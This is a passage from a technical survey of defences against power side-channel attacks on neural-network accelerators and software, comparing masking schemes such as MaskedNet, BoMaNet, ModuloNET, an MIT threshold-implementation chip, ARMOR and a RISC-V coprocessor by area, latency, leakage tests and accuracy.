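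A designer can keep part of the saving by fixing in advance which weights are zero. In a 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference* (2025) describes an accelerator that skips these weights, avoiding about half of the multiplications. Since it skips the same ones for every input, the skipping reveals nothing about the user's data. However, removing half the weights may reduce accuracy or require retraining, and the designer gives up the savings from zeros in the input. The power signal may also reveal the positions of the zero weights, which matters if the weights need protecting.

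## Masking in dedicated circuits

Masking splits each secret value into new random shares on every run to protect against the power leakage that remains in constant-time code. Designers of cipher chips have used it for two decades. Adapting it to neural networks took several attempts because these networks use ordinary integer arithmetic and decisions such as whether a total is negative.

### Computing on shares

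Arithmetic masking splits a number into shares that add up to it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed modulus, 256 in this example. To split 20, the circuit draws a random number, say 200, as the first share. The second share is 20 − 200 = −180, which wraps around to 76. The circuit draws a new random number to split a second number, 37.

| Value | First share | Second share | Shares added, modulo 256 |
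|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 76 | 20 |
| 37 | 90 | 203 | 37 |
| 20 + 37 | 34 | 23 | 57 |
| 20 × 3 | 88 | 228 | 60 |

In the last two rows, the circuit works on each column separately and never combines the two shares of a number. The first share is drawn at random. The second is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, because each possible value of the first share gives a different second share. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 20.

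When each value is split into two arithmetic shares, adding two values takes two additions, and multiplying a value by a known weight takes two multiplications. A neuron's weighted sum uses only these two operations, so arithmetic shares suit it well.

Boolean masking works on bits instead. The shares combine through XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Splitting 5 (0101 in binary) with the random number 1100 gives a second share of 1001. An XOR of two masked values again takes one operation per share, but an AND does not. If $a = a_0 \oplus a_1$ and $b = b_0 \oplus b_1$, then

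$$ab = a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1$$

The two middle products are cross terms, which mix the first share of one value with the second share of the other. The circuit has to put them somewhere. If it simply combined the first two products into one output share, that share would be $a_0(b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0b$, which equals the secret $b$ whenever $a_0$ is 1. The usual solution is to add a fresh random bit $r$ to both cross terms:

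$$c_0 = a_0b_0 \oplus (a_0b_1 \oplus r), \qquad c_1 = a_1b_1 \oplus (a_1b_0 \oplus r)$$

The two copies of $r$ cancel when the output shares are combined. Masking replaces one AND gate with four AND gates, four XOR gates and a supply of random bits. This version is called domain-oriented masking, and Google's OpenTitan security chip uses it, according to *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (Dubey and Aysu, 2023).

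### Glitches and the registers they force

The formulas describe what the gates output once they have settled. Signals take different times to travel along different wires, so a gate may switch several times before it settles, and each switch, or glitch, draws power. If $r$ arrives late, the circuit for $c_0$ briefly outputs $a_0b$, the value that $r$ is meant to hide.

Designers prevent this with registers, which hold a signal back until the next clock tick. The circuit adds $r$ to the cross term, stores the result in a register, and only then combines it with the other product. The gate in Kumar, Gierlichs and Verbauwhede (2026), *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Randomness Optimization in First-Order Masked Circuits*, contains four such registers. Registers take up area, and each layer of them adds a clock cycle.

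To prove that a gadget is secure, designers now usually use the glitch-extended probing model, which assumes that an attacker who probes one wire also sees every signal that feeds it, back to the last register. A first-order gadget passes if no single probe of this kind reveals anything about the secret.

### Why the sign is expensive

A circuit cannot tell from 200 or 76 alone whether the number the two shares represent is positive. In the usual binary format, the sign is the top bit, and the top bit of a sum depends on the carries from all the lower bits. Computing each carry takes AND gates, so finding the sign of a total held in arithmetic shares requires a chain or tree of masked AND gates across the full width of the number.

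To compute ReLU, the circuit extracts the sign of the total and ANDs it with every bit of the total. Similarly, to choose the final class, the circuit finds the largest of ten totals by repeatedly subtracting one from another and using the sign of the difference to select the larger.

With Boolean shares, the sign is the top bit of each share, but every addition needs masked carries. A neuron with 784 inputs must compute masked carries about 784 times if it uses Boolean shares, but only once if it uses arithmetic shares and converts them at the end. However, arithmetic shares leaked in the first design that used them.

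### Masking the sums and hiding the sign

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) describes the first neural-network circuit with countermeasures against power analysis. The circuit runs a binarized network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. A tree of adders sums all the inputs of a neuron in parallel. The protected version splits each pixel, but not the weights, into two arithmetic shares and sends the two sets of shares through the tree one after the other. An attacker who doesn't know the random shares can't predict the sums, and so can't test guesses about the weights.

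The adders used ordinary integer arithmetic, which does not wrap around like the modular arithmetic that ciphers mostly use. The share $x - r$ could therefore be negative, and how often that happens depends on $x$. With $r$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 255, the share is zero or positive 79% of the time for a pixel with value 200, but only 20% of the time for a pixel with value 50. The sign bit therefore leaks information about the pixel, even if the other bits are random.

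Dubey and colleagues hid the sign bit by computing it in logic that also produces the opposite value, so that the same number of wires should switch either way. The balance was imperfect, and a statistical test could tell the bit's two values apart after 40,000 traces.

Protection raised the running time from 3,192 clock cycles to 7,248, a factor of 2.3, mainly because the two sets of shares take turns in the adder tree. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 2.8, which doesn't match its cycle counts. The number of lookup tables rose from 20,296 to 55,508 and the number of flip-flops from 18,733 to 33,290, so their combined total also rose by a factor of 2.3.

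A first-order attack broke the unprotected circuit with about 200 traces and failed against the protected one with 100,000, but a second-order attack broke the protected circuit with only about 3,700. In the simplest case, the secret is a single bit split into two shares. If the secret is 0, the shares are either both 0 or both 1, so a circuit that handles them together contains either zero or two 1s. If the secret is 1, it always contains exactly one. The average number of 1s is the same in both cases, but the spread differs. The attacker subtracts the average from each trace and squares the result, which turns the difference in spread into a difference in averages.

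On this board, protection raised the number of traces a capable attacker needed about eighteenfold, not five hundredfold. The board had very little noise, and a noisier device would have been harder to attack.

### Masking every gate

The same three researchers then removed the need for hiding in *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), which uses Boolean shares for all the arithmetic in a similar network with 1,010 neurons in each hidden layer. In the first layer, a small lookup table uses the weight to select either a pixel or its negative, then adds a random bit to the result before releasing it. Every later intermediate value is in shares, including the running maximum in the output layer. The weights in memory are still not split into shares, and the design is not meant to protect the user's input.

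This network performs all its additions in turn on a single adder. The unprotected adder takes one cycle per addition. The masked version, which adds 20-bit numbers and has registers at every stage, takes 100 cycles, plus one to store the total. Each addition needs the previous total, so a neuron with 784 inputs would take 79,184 cycles instead of 784.

Dubey and colleagues avoided the wait by interleaving neurons. While the first neuron's addition moves through the adder, the circuit starts additions for the second, the third and so on up to the 101st, by which time the first result is ready. The adder accepts new numbers on every cycle, and the whole inference takes 2.94 million cycles instead of 2.85 million, an increase of about 3.5%. Part of the increase comes from the output layer, which has too few neurons to fill the adder.

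The 3.5% leaves out most of the cost. Interleaving requires storage for 101 running totals and the logic to switch between them.

| | Lookup tables | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1,833 | 1,125 |
| Protected | 9,833 | 7,624 |
| Of which for interleaving | 5,337 | 4,040 |

The protected circuit is 5.9 times as large as the unprotected one, and almost two thirds of the added area is there to keep latency down. Its area-delay product is about 6.1 times as high. If logic limits how many copies fit on a chip, a chip filled with protected copies would recognise about a sixth as many digits per second as one filled with unprotected copies.

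Interleaving was still a good decision. Without it, the circuit would be only about 2.7 times as large as the unprotected one but roughly 100 times as slow, with an area-delay product around 275 times as high. The benefit depends on having enough independent neurons. *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) gives BoMaNet's latency overhead as 101 times for a run of 50 multiply-accumulates. That figure is for one neuron, with no other work to fill the adder, while the 3.5% overhead is for a complete inference.

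The area figure also excludes memory. Both versions use 163 blocks of memory, so if memory runs out before logic does, the same number of copies will fit on the chip with or without protection, and throughput will hardly change.

The masked circuit passed the leakage test with two million traces, except at the start, where the raw pixels enter. Recording those traces took a week and produced 28 terabytes, because each inference lasts 122 milliseconds. A second-order test detected no leakage in the complete network with a million traces, but did detect it in 32 isolated copies of the masked AND gate with 500,000 traces, as expected with two shares.

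### A faster adder, and a cheaper gate that leaks

Most of the extra area came from waiting for the adder, so a faster adder should make the whole circuit smaller. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) replaced the original adder, which passed each carry to the next bit in turn, with a Kogge–Stone adder, which combines carries in a tree and needs 31 cycles. The circuit then has to interleave only 32 neurons.

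The lookup tables for interleaving fell from 5,486 to 1,792, but the tree contains more AND gates and so needs more random bits. The random-number generators grew from 1,188 lookup tables to 3,112 and the adder from 929 to 1,572, which offset most of that reduction. Overall, lookup tables fell by 11% and flip-flops by 3%.

The paper reports that the area-delay overhead fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times. Those figures match the ratios of lookup tables alone. Dubey and colleagues justify this by saying that their chip runs out of lookup tables first. With flip-flops and clock cycles included, the overhead falls from about 6.1 to 5.7 times. They also added shuffling, which used only 16 more lookup tables.

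They also tested the AND gate without internal registers, packing the whole gate into one lookup table. This reduced the circuit's area by a factor of two to three, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, but glitches inside the table produced detectable leakage after 270,000 traces.

Dubey and colleagues argue that such a gate could be good enough. An attacker can extract networks of this kind from their outputs alone with a few million queries, so withstanding more traces than that adds little protection. The reasoning is sensible, but the compact gate starts to leak well below a few million traces. Detecting a leak is easier than recovering weights from it, however, and nobody in this work measured how many traces the recovery would take.

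### Changing the network to suit the masking

MaskedNet leaked because integers have a sign, and BoMaNet was large because Boolean additions need masked carries. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by changing the network's arithmetic so that all sums wrap around at 32,768. Totals from 0 to 16,383 count as positive, and negative totals wrap into the upper half of the range. Wrapping makes the arithmetic shares uniformly random and leaves no separate sign bit to leak.

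The circuit splits the inputs into arithmetic shares and adds up each set of shares in its own adder. At the end of each neuron's computation, a tree of masked AND gates determines which half of the range the total lies in. The result is a pair of Boolean shares, which another gadget converts back into arithmetic shares for the next layer. The output layer uses Boolean shares throughout because it consists of comparisons.

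For a 15-bit adder, Dubey and colleagues estimate that Boolean masking needs about 716 lookup tables, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per cycle. Arithmetic masking needs a second ordinary adder, with 5 to 10 lookup tables, and 15 random bits. The saving on the complete circuit is much smaller because the conversions and comparisons also need hardware. The complete circuit has 5,635 lookup tables and 5,009 flip-flops, which is 42.6% and 34.2% fewer than BoMaNet. It is 3.6 times as large as an unprotected network and takes practically the same number of cycles.

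A second version with a convolution layer has a lower overhead of about 2.5 times. But masking adds nearly as much hardware, around 6,900 lookup tables and flip-flops compared with 7,700 in the first version. The ratio is lower mostly because the unprotected convolution circuit is larger, with more control logic that needs no masking.

### What this does to accuracy

Unlike masking itself, modular arithmetic can change the network's answers, because a positive total above half the modulus wraps into the negative range. In tests by Dubey and colleagues, the network misread 35.86% of handwritten digits with a modulus of 8,192, but 1.5% with 16,384 and 1.23% with 32,768. The right modulus depends on the data, so inputs unlike the training examples could produce totals that wrap.

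With a large enough modulus, the loss is small.

| Network | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network at full precision | 99.06% | 88.32% |
| Binarized network | 99.04% | 88.60% |
| Binarized network with modular arithmetic | 98.77% | 87.83% |

Neither the binary weights nor the modular arithmetic reduces accuracy much here, but these tasks are easy. The best CIFAR-10 result the paper lists is 99.70%, from a much more elaborate full-precision network. Moving from that network to the masked design would lower accuracy by about 12 percentage points, nearly all of it because the masked network is simpler.

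The accuracy and hardware figures also come from different networks. The photograph classifier in the table has six convolution layers and ran in software. The masked circuit has one convolution layer, partly because a complete design would not fit on the chip.

### Masking the weights as well

MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET randomise the values that the weights act on, but they store and read the weights unmasked. The usual leakage test can't show whether this is safe, because the weights are the same in both sets of traces, so the power drawn by reading them cancels out. Correlation power analysis with varying inputs would miss any leakage from these reads for the same reason.

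In a template attack, an attacker with an identical device records the reading each possible weight produces, then searches for those patterns in the target's traces. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that unmasked weights are exposed to this attack and exclude it from their claims.

A chip from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology masks both the weights and the inputs. Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power and Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*. The weights arrive encrypted, and a protected unit decrypts them directly into shares. The chip also handles multi-bit weights, unlike the earlier designs, which are binarized.

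It splits every value into three shares so that glitches can't recombine them. In this scheme, known as a threshold implementation, each output share of an AND gate leaves out one share of every input:

$$p_1 = a_2b_2 \oplus a_2b_3 \oplus a_3b_2$$

The circuit for $p_1$ never receives $a_1$ or $b_1$, so its signals can't reveal $a$ or $b$, whatever order they arrive in. The other two output shares are computed the same way, for a total of nine products instead of the four needed with two shares. According to Maji, the gates also use fresh random bits.

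Protection increased the chip's area, including memory, by 64% and its latency by 40%. Energy per multiply-accumulate rose by a factor of 5.5, from 2.1 to 11.5 picojoules.

The unprotected circuit failed the leakage test after about 1,200 traces, and the protected one still passed with two million. If the noise was the same for both, the difference between the two averages that the test compares must be at least 40 times smaller in the protected circuit.

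### Fixed-point numbers

Many small devices use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. If the last two bits are the fraction, the integer 20 represents 5. Multiplying two such numbers produces extra fractional bits, which the circuit has to drop. Dropping them is trivial for an ordinary number but can give a wrong result when the number is split into shares.

The value 20 can also be split into 136 and 140, which add up to 276 and wrap around to 20. Dropping the lowest two bits from each share gives 34 and 35, and their sum is 69 instead of 5. The error is 64, or 256 divided by 4, because the sum of the shares wrapped around before the division but not after it. Treating the shares as signed numbers makes such errors rarer but does not prevent this one.

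One masked accelerator for fixed-point feed-forward networks uses an existing arithmetic masking scheme that its designers had to modify to prevent incorrect results. Tests of such a design should compare its outputs with those of the unprotected network over many random splits of the masked values, because a short test may miss an occasional large error.

### The designs side by side

Each overhead in the table is relative to an unprotected version of the same design. "Values in progress" means the sums and activations inside the network.

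| Design | What it masks | Area | Latency | Area × latency | Traces in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Inputs and values in progress, with sign bits only hidden | 2.3× | 2.3× | 5.2× | 100,000 (attack) |
| BoMaNet | Values in progress | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× | 2 million |
| BoMaNet with the faster adder | Values in progress | 5.5× | 1.03× | 5.7× | 2 million |
| ModuloNET | Inputs and values in progress | 3.6× | 1.00× | 3.6× | 2 million |
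| MIT chip | Weights, inputs and values in progress | 1.6× | 1.4× | 2.3× | Over 2 million |

The first two designs, MaskedNet and BoMaNet, differ greatly in area and latency, but multiplying area by latency gives similar results for both. MaskedNet reuses its adders and takes longer, while BoMaNet uses more hardware to run faster.

The MIT chip seems to have the lowest overhead, but its area figure includes memory, while the others count only logic. Its latency figure is also for 50 multiply-accumulates, not a full inference. Protection multiplies its energy use by 5.5, so it may not have the lowest overall overhead for a given device. A proper comparison would need the energy overhead of the other designs.

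The tests also differ in coverage. The BoMaNet traces cover the complete inference, while Dubey and colleagues tested the faster adder only on selected parts of a run. ModuloNET's main test used a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer instead of 1,024. Dubey and colleagues justify the smaller network by pointing out that the circuit repeats the same steps for every neuron. They also used ten million traces to test a short, randomly chosen part of the run and found no first-order leakage.

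Overheads of this size are normal for early masked hardware. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026) report that masking ML-DSA, a digital-signature scheme, takes about six times the area in Caliptra, a security component for larger chips. Their redesign of one arithmetic step ran 12.1 times as fast with 86.7% fewer lookup tables. Masked neural networks have had much less of this redesign work, so the figures in the table are unlikely to be the lowest possible.

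### The supply of random bits

BoMaNet uses 73 random bits per clock cycle, and ModuloNET uses 96. ModuloNET takes 2.9 million cycles to recognise one digit, so its generators produce about 280 million random bits (35 megabytes) per inference, or 96 for every one-bit weight.

The protection depends entirely on this supply. When Dubey and colleagues switched off BoMaNet's generators, leakage appeared throughout the run. In the version with the faster adder, the generators account for 36% of the lookup tables and 39% of the flip-flops.

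Reusing a random bit saves hardware but can be unsafe, because combining two values with the same mask may cancel it out. Kumar and colleagues worked out when reuse is safe. They start from the masked AND gate, whose first output share simplifies to $a_0b \oplus r$. The random bit that masked $b$ no longer appears in this share and is not passed on, so another part of the circuit may be able to reuse it.

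The method traces every random bit through the circuit and lists which ones a single glitch-extended probe could observe together, since those must remain different. Deciding which bits to share is then a graph-colouring problem, in which each random bit is a point, a line joins any two that must differ, and points of the same colour share one physical bit. For a 32-bit Kogge–Stone adder, the number of random inputs fell from 259 to 27. Across the four kinds of 32-bit adder tested, the reduction was between 79% and 90%. The method changes only the wiring of the random inputs and is proven to preserve first-order security.

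If the method saved 90% of the random bits in the network with the faster adder, and the generators shrank in proportion, the area overhead would drop from 5.5 to about 3.7 times. This estimate is optimistic because that network uses a different masked AND gate and 20-bit numbers. Kumar and colleagues also checked their circuits with an analysis tool, not by measuring a chip.

Savings also depend on the circuit's structure. Kumar and colleagues describe the gains on a component of the AES cipher as more modest. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Latency Low-Randomness First-Order OPINI Gadgets and Their Formal Verification*, redesigned the gadget itself. On a component of the Ascon cipher, their version used 28% fewer random bits and 21% less area than an earlier low-latency gadget.

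### From digit recognisers to current models

BoMaNet has about 2.8 million one-bit weights, which fit in 355 kilobytes. More recent work does not always use larger networks. *ARMOR* (2026) presents masked gadgets for activation functions and the final choice of class, and reports tests on a digit recogniser with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons.

A language model with seven billion 8-bit weights would have about 2,500 times as many weights as BoMaNet and need about 20,000 times the storage. With BoMaNet's single adder and 24 MHz clock, even one operation per weight would take nearly five minutes per generated token. At ModuloNET's rate of 96 random bits per weight, each token would also require 84 gigabytes of random data. Real hardware for such models performs thousands of operations in parallel, which would reduce the time per token but require the generators to supply random bits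 thousands of times faster.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain operations that these designs never had to mask. In a fully connected layer, one factor of each product is a weight. If the weight stays whole, the circuit needs one multiplication per share. Attention, the step in which a transformer relates each piece of text to the others, multiplies activations by other activations. Both factors are then in shares:

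$$(x_0 + x_1)(y_0 + y_1) = x_0y_0 + x_0y_1 + x_1y_0 + x_1y_1$$

Each product becomes four full-width multiplications, and the cross terms need fresh random numbers. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, and normalisation usually adds a square root. All of these are harder to mask than the sign function of a binarized network, so multiplying the overheads in the table by the size of a transformer would underestimate the overhead of masking it.

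Larger models also have to keep their weights in external memory, while BoMaNet and ModuloNET hold everything on the chip. The weights would have to arrive encrypted, and the chip would need a protected unit to decrypt them, like the one on the MIT chip. Dubey and colleagues expect moving data to become the main bottleneck as networks grow. If so, the arithmetic units would often be idle while data is moved, and masking might add less latency than it does in a small network. Every operation would still need the extra energy and random bits.

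## Masking in software and on programmable processors

Most small devices run their networks as software on a processor that the device's maker cannot change. Masking still works there, but the processor handles the shares one after another, so protection adds running time and memory instead of circuit area. The processor can also bring the two shares of a value together inside its registers, even though no instruction combines them.

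### How a processor recombines shares

Suppose a program overwrites one Boolean share in a register with the other share of the same value. The register's power consumption depends on how many bits flip, and the bits that flip are those where the shares differ, which are the 1 bits of the secret value. The table shows three ways to split the value 5 (0101 in binary).

| First share | Second share | Bits that flip |
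|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1001 | 2 |
| 0011 | 0110 | 2 |
| 1110 | 1011 | 2 |

The shares change on every run, but the number of bit flips always equals the number of ones in the binary form of 5. Ordinary correlation power analysis therefore works on this signal as if there were no masking.

Arithmetic shares also leak, though less regularly. With 8-bit numbers, the two shares of −1 always differ in all eight bits, while the two shares of 1 differ in about six on average. If a processor overwrote one share of a binarized network's weight with the other, an attacker could tell whether the weight was 1 or −1.

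The same thing can happen on the bus to memory and in internal registers that no instruction can address. Security proofs usually leave these effects out. De Grandmaison, Heydemann and Meunier built a tool that models them for the ARM Cortex-M3. A programmer can reduce the problem by overwriting a register with an unrelated number between two shares, or by reordering instructions so that the shares never follow each other. In C, however, the compiler chooses the registers and much of the instruction order. When Gerard and Guerreau masked an encryption scheme, they expected their plain C version to leak and wrote the basic gadgets by hand in assembly for the Cortex-M4.

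Masked software that is secure on one processor may not be secure on another, or after a compiler update. Gigerl (2023) concludes that the processor and the masked software have to be matched to each other. Beckers ran published masked programs on a common microcontroller and found keys that a first-order attack could recover, as well as random-number generators that the programmers had set up incorrectly.

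### Gadgets for a whole network

In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) published a C library that masks ordinary feed-forward and convolutional networks, not only binarized ones. The library stores values as 32-bit fixed-point numbers and splits both the inputs and the weights into two arithmetic shares.

The weighted sum needs two running totals. If input $x_k$ has shares $x_{k,0}$ and $x_{k,1}$, and weight $w_k$ has shares $w_{k,0}$ and $w_{k,1}$, the program computes

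$$c_0 = -r + \sum_k (x_{k,0}w_{k,1} + x_{k,1}w_{k,0}), \qquad c_1 = r + \sum_k (x_{k,0}w_{k,0} + x_{k,1}w_{k,1})$$

Both totals must include the random number $r$ before the first product is added. The same $r$ then protects the whole sum, however many inputs the neuron has. Each multiplication becomes four because the weights are masked too.

For ReLU, the library converts the total to Boolean shares, takes the top bit of each, converts the resulting bit back to arithmetic shares, and multiplies the total by it. This takes 174 elementary operations per neuron, compared with two in the unprotected version. In a neuron with 784 inputs, the masked weighted sum takes far more, roughly 6,300 operations. The sum for a 3 × 3 filter on a single channel takes 72, so ReLU takes most of the time there.

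Gadgets that are secure on their own can leak when combined. A gadget that adds $x$ and $y$ share by share outputs $x_0 + y_0$, which still contains $x_0$. If the next gadget combines that output with $x_1$, one calculation uses both shares of $x$, and the proof for $x$ no longer holds. Athanasiou and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a fresh random number from one share and adding it to the other, which makes each output share independent of the inputs. They prove that all their gadgets have this property, known as strong non-interference, and that a network built from them reveals nothing to an attacker who observes any one intermediate value.

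The proof does not cover a register whose power consumption depends on two successive values. Athanasiou and colleagues treat such effects as a separate question, but they measured a complete network on a Cortex-M4. With a million traces, it passed the leakage test and failed a second-order test, as expected with two shares. The network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and a PC supplied all the shares and random numbers. A full-size network that generates its own masks has many more places where it could leak.

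Splitting values into more shares should stop second-order attacks, but it increases running time further and may still not be enough on small processors. Bronchain and Standaert (2021), in *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, attacked encryption software with more than two shares on a Cortex-M0 and a Cortex-M3.

### Reusing random numbers

A fully connected layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons needs $mn + 9m$ random numbers per inference if every weight and every gadget gets its own. With 784 inputs and 512 neurons, the total is 406,016. Athanasiou and colleagues reduced this total to nine for the whole layer.

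The neurons in a layer do not feed into one another, so all the weights in a layer can share one mask, and every neuron can use the same random numbers in its gadgets. Max-pooling is an exception, because each comparison uses the result of the previous one, and a repeated mask could cancel out. Max-pooling therefore needs nine new random numbers per comparison, although separate pooling windows can share them.

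The table shows the effect on a digit recogniser with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, running on a desktop Intel processor.

| Version | Clock cycles | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.06 million | – |
| Masked, with constants in place of random numbers | 5.73 million | 5.4× |
| Masked, with a new random number for every use | 33.6 million | 32× |
| Masked, with reuse | 5.83 million | 5.5× |

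Without reuse, the software generator would take up 83% of the running time. With it, random numbers add almost nothing.

Reusing masks may also make accidental recombination worse. If two neighbouring weights are equal and have the same mask, their shares are identical, and a register that receives one share after the other flips no bits. Some bits flip if the weights differ, so an attacker might learn which weights are equal. The version with reuse passed the same leakage test on the Cortex-M4, but that network had only eight weights, and the test would miss this leak if both sets of traces used the same weights.

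### The slowdown

With reuse, masking slowed the fully connected networks by a factor of 5.4 to 5.6 and the two convolutional networks by factors of 3.3 and 2.3. Athanasiou and colleagues attribute the lower figures to convolution using data that lie closer together in memory, which the processor spends less time fetching. The convolution figures are still surprisingly low, since masking turns every multiplication into four. The slowdown would probably be larger when measured against a faster unprotected convolution routine.

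The fully connected baseline is also slow, at about nine cycles per multiply-accumulate, while a desktop processor with vector instructions can complete several in one cycle. Vector instructions would speed up the masked version too, so the ratio might not change much, but software can achieve lower cycle counts than these.

On the Cortex-M4, the slowdown was 5.6-fold, close to the desktop result. Athanasiou and colleagues had to reduce the input from 784 values to 250 to fit the network into memory. Masking doubles the space each value needs, so a 32-bit weight takes eight bytes, compared with one byte in an unprotected 8-bit network. A small microcontroller may therefore lack the memory for software masking even when the slowdown would be acceptable.

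### How a faulty gadget lowers accuracy

The 2022 library has one gadget that is only approximately correct, so masking can change the network's answers. After each weighted sum, this gadget drops six excess fractional bits from each share separately. The result is usually off by at most one unit in the last place, or 1/64. Occasionally the shares wrap around and the gadget does not correct for it, as in the example with 136 and 140. The result is then off by about a million, while legitimate values in this library lie between roughly −1,000 and 1,000.

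If the total was positive, the error makes it a very large negative number, which ReLU sets to zero, so the network loses one neuron's output for that input. If the total was negative, the error makes it a very large positive number that outweighs all the other values entering the next layer.

The chance of a large error is at most about 1 in 33,000 per truncation. A network with 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs performs 522 truncations, so up to 1.6% of its inferences could contain a large error. A convolutional network truncates once for every position of every filter, which can be thousands of times per image. The larger convolutional network in the 2022 tests lost the most accuracy, 0.33 percentage points. The other networks ranged from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.19, mostly due to chance in how borderline images were classified.

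*ARMOR* removes the flawed gadgets that reduce accuracy and applies its own to a binarized network. Such a network does not need truncation, because multiplying a whole number by 1 or −1 creates no extra fractional bits. Both projects tested a binarized digit recogniser with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs.

| | Accuracy before masking | Change due to masking |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 library, new random numbers for every use | 57.61% | −0.11 points |
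| 2022 library, with reuse | 57.61% | −0.06 points |
| ARMOR | 89.03% | none |

In *ARMOR*'s benchmark, the hidden and output layers gave the same results with and without masking over 10,000 images. The network misread 1,097 of the images either way. The gap between 57.61% and 89.03% accuracy comes from differences between the networks, and ARMOR's repair recovers only about a tenth of a percentage point.

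### Finding the sign with lookup tables

The 2022 library converts to Boolean shares with a 31-iteration loop that propagates carries one bit at a time, although ReLU and the final choice of class use only the top bit, which holds the sign. *ARMOR* finds the sign with lookup tables instead.

A typical masked table handles four bits at a time. The program adjusts the shares so that the second equals a random number $r$, then computes whether adding $r$ produces a carry for each of the 16 possible first shares. If $r$ is 5, only the values from 11 to 15 produce one. The program XORs all 16 answers with a random bit and stores them, and one lookup then returns the masked carry. The position in the table is a random share and the stored answer has its own mask, so neither alone reveals the carry. A 32-bit number has eight groups of four bits, so eight lookups can replace the 31 rounds, with a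 slightly larger table to include the carry from the previous group.

ARMOR reports a 42% performance improvement over the 2022 method. The slowdown for a binarized network would fall from 5.4 to about 3.1 if this means 42% fewer cycles, or to about 3.8 if it means 42% more inferences per second. Faster sign extraction probably explains only part of the gain, because ReLU and the choice of class make up about 3% of the work in a network of this shape, by the operation counts in the 2022 paper. The rest more likely comes from simpler arithmetic for one-bit weights, since the 2022 library multiplies by 1 and −1 as if they were any other 32-bit numbers.

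The public benchmark counts cycles on a desktop x86 processor and has no results from an embedded device. The 2022 method's slowdown was nearly the same on both kinds of processor, which gives some reason to expect ARMOR's gain to carry over. But tables rely on memory, and a microcontroller's memory behaves differently from a desktop's. ARMOR's code has the "available" badge in IACR's *TCHES 2026 Artifacts* (2026), which confirms that others can download it but not that it works as described.

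### A processor with a masked coprocessor

A designer who can add a circuit but wants to keep the network programmable can combine the two approaches. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues attached a masked circuit to a small processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may extend. They added five instructions to control the circuit and wrapped them in a C library, so the programmer calls one function per layer without handling any shares.

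The coprocessor has two multiply-accumulate units, which divide the ordinary products between them when masking is off. When masking is on, each unit processes one set of shares, which roughly halves the speed. A binarized network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs takes 10,150 cycles with masking, up from 4,997 without it. If the second unit were left idle in unprotected mode, the measured slowdown could be almost zero, even though the protected speed would be the same.

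The programmer can also switch masking off for individual layers, which saves time when the early layers come from a public model and only the last ones were trained privately. In leakage tests with a million traces per set, the unmasked layers failed and the masked ones passed, except when the raw pixels enter. A correlation attack succeeded after 6,000 traces with masking off but failed with a million traces when masking was on.

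The whole system uses 8,778 lookup tables and flip-flops, including 2,049 for the processor and 6,001 for the masked network unit. ModuloNET, which has no processor, uses 10,644. Dubey and colleagues scaled the latencies of both designs to the network with 512 hidden neurons. They estimated 467,000 cycles for the coprocessor, 14% more than for ModuloNET and 42 times fewer than for the 2022 software.

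In the comparison with software, Dubey and colleagues label the figure of 19.68 million cycles as a microcontroller result, but it is the desktop count from the 2022 paper. A microcontroller would probably need more cycles, since a desktop processor can execute several instructions at once. However, the software handles weights of any value, while the measured coprocessor handles only one-bit weights. Dubey and colleagues outline a version for 8-bit networks but report no measurements of it.

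### Choosing a route for a deadline

Suppose a device has to recognise a digit within 50 milliseconds, using the binarized network with 512 hidden neurons. Its microcontroller runs at 168 MHz, and we optimistically assume that the desktop cycle counts hold on it. Unprotected inference then takes 3.6 million cycles, or about 22 milliseconds, so protection can slow it by a factor of at most 2.3.

| Route | Clock cycles | Clock speed | Latency | Within 50 ms? |
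|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 software | 19.7 million | 168 MHz | 117 ms | No |
| ARMOR | 11.4–13.9 million | 168 MHz | 68–83 ms | No |
| RISC-V with coprocessor | 0.467 million | 10 MHz | 47 ms | Yes |
| ModuloNET | 0.41 million | 10 MHz | 41 ms | Yes |

The range for ARMOR covers both interpretations of its 42% figure. Dubey and colleagues tested the coprocessor at 10 MHz, and a faster clock would shorten both hardware latencies in proportion.

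The coprocessor is the better choice here if the network's shape may change after the device ships. ModuloNET is better if the shape will not change and the extra six milliseconds matter. Both require a new chip or an FPGA. With a deadline of 150 milliseconds, the 2022 software would be fast enough on the existing microcontroller, provided the masked weights fit in its memory.

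## Shuffling operations and adding electrical noise

If masking is too slow or too large for a device, its designer can leave the secret values unsplit and make their signal harder to read, either by running extra circuits that draw power at random or by shuffling the order of the operations. Neither method changes what the network computes, so neither lowers its accuracy. (Reordering floating-point additions can alter the last digit of a total, but whole-number totals stay the same.) Adding noise to the weights or activations is a different kind of defence, because it changes the network's answers.

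### Noise and averaging

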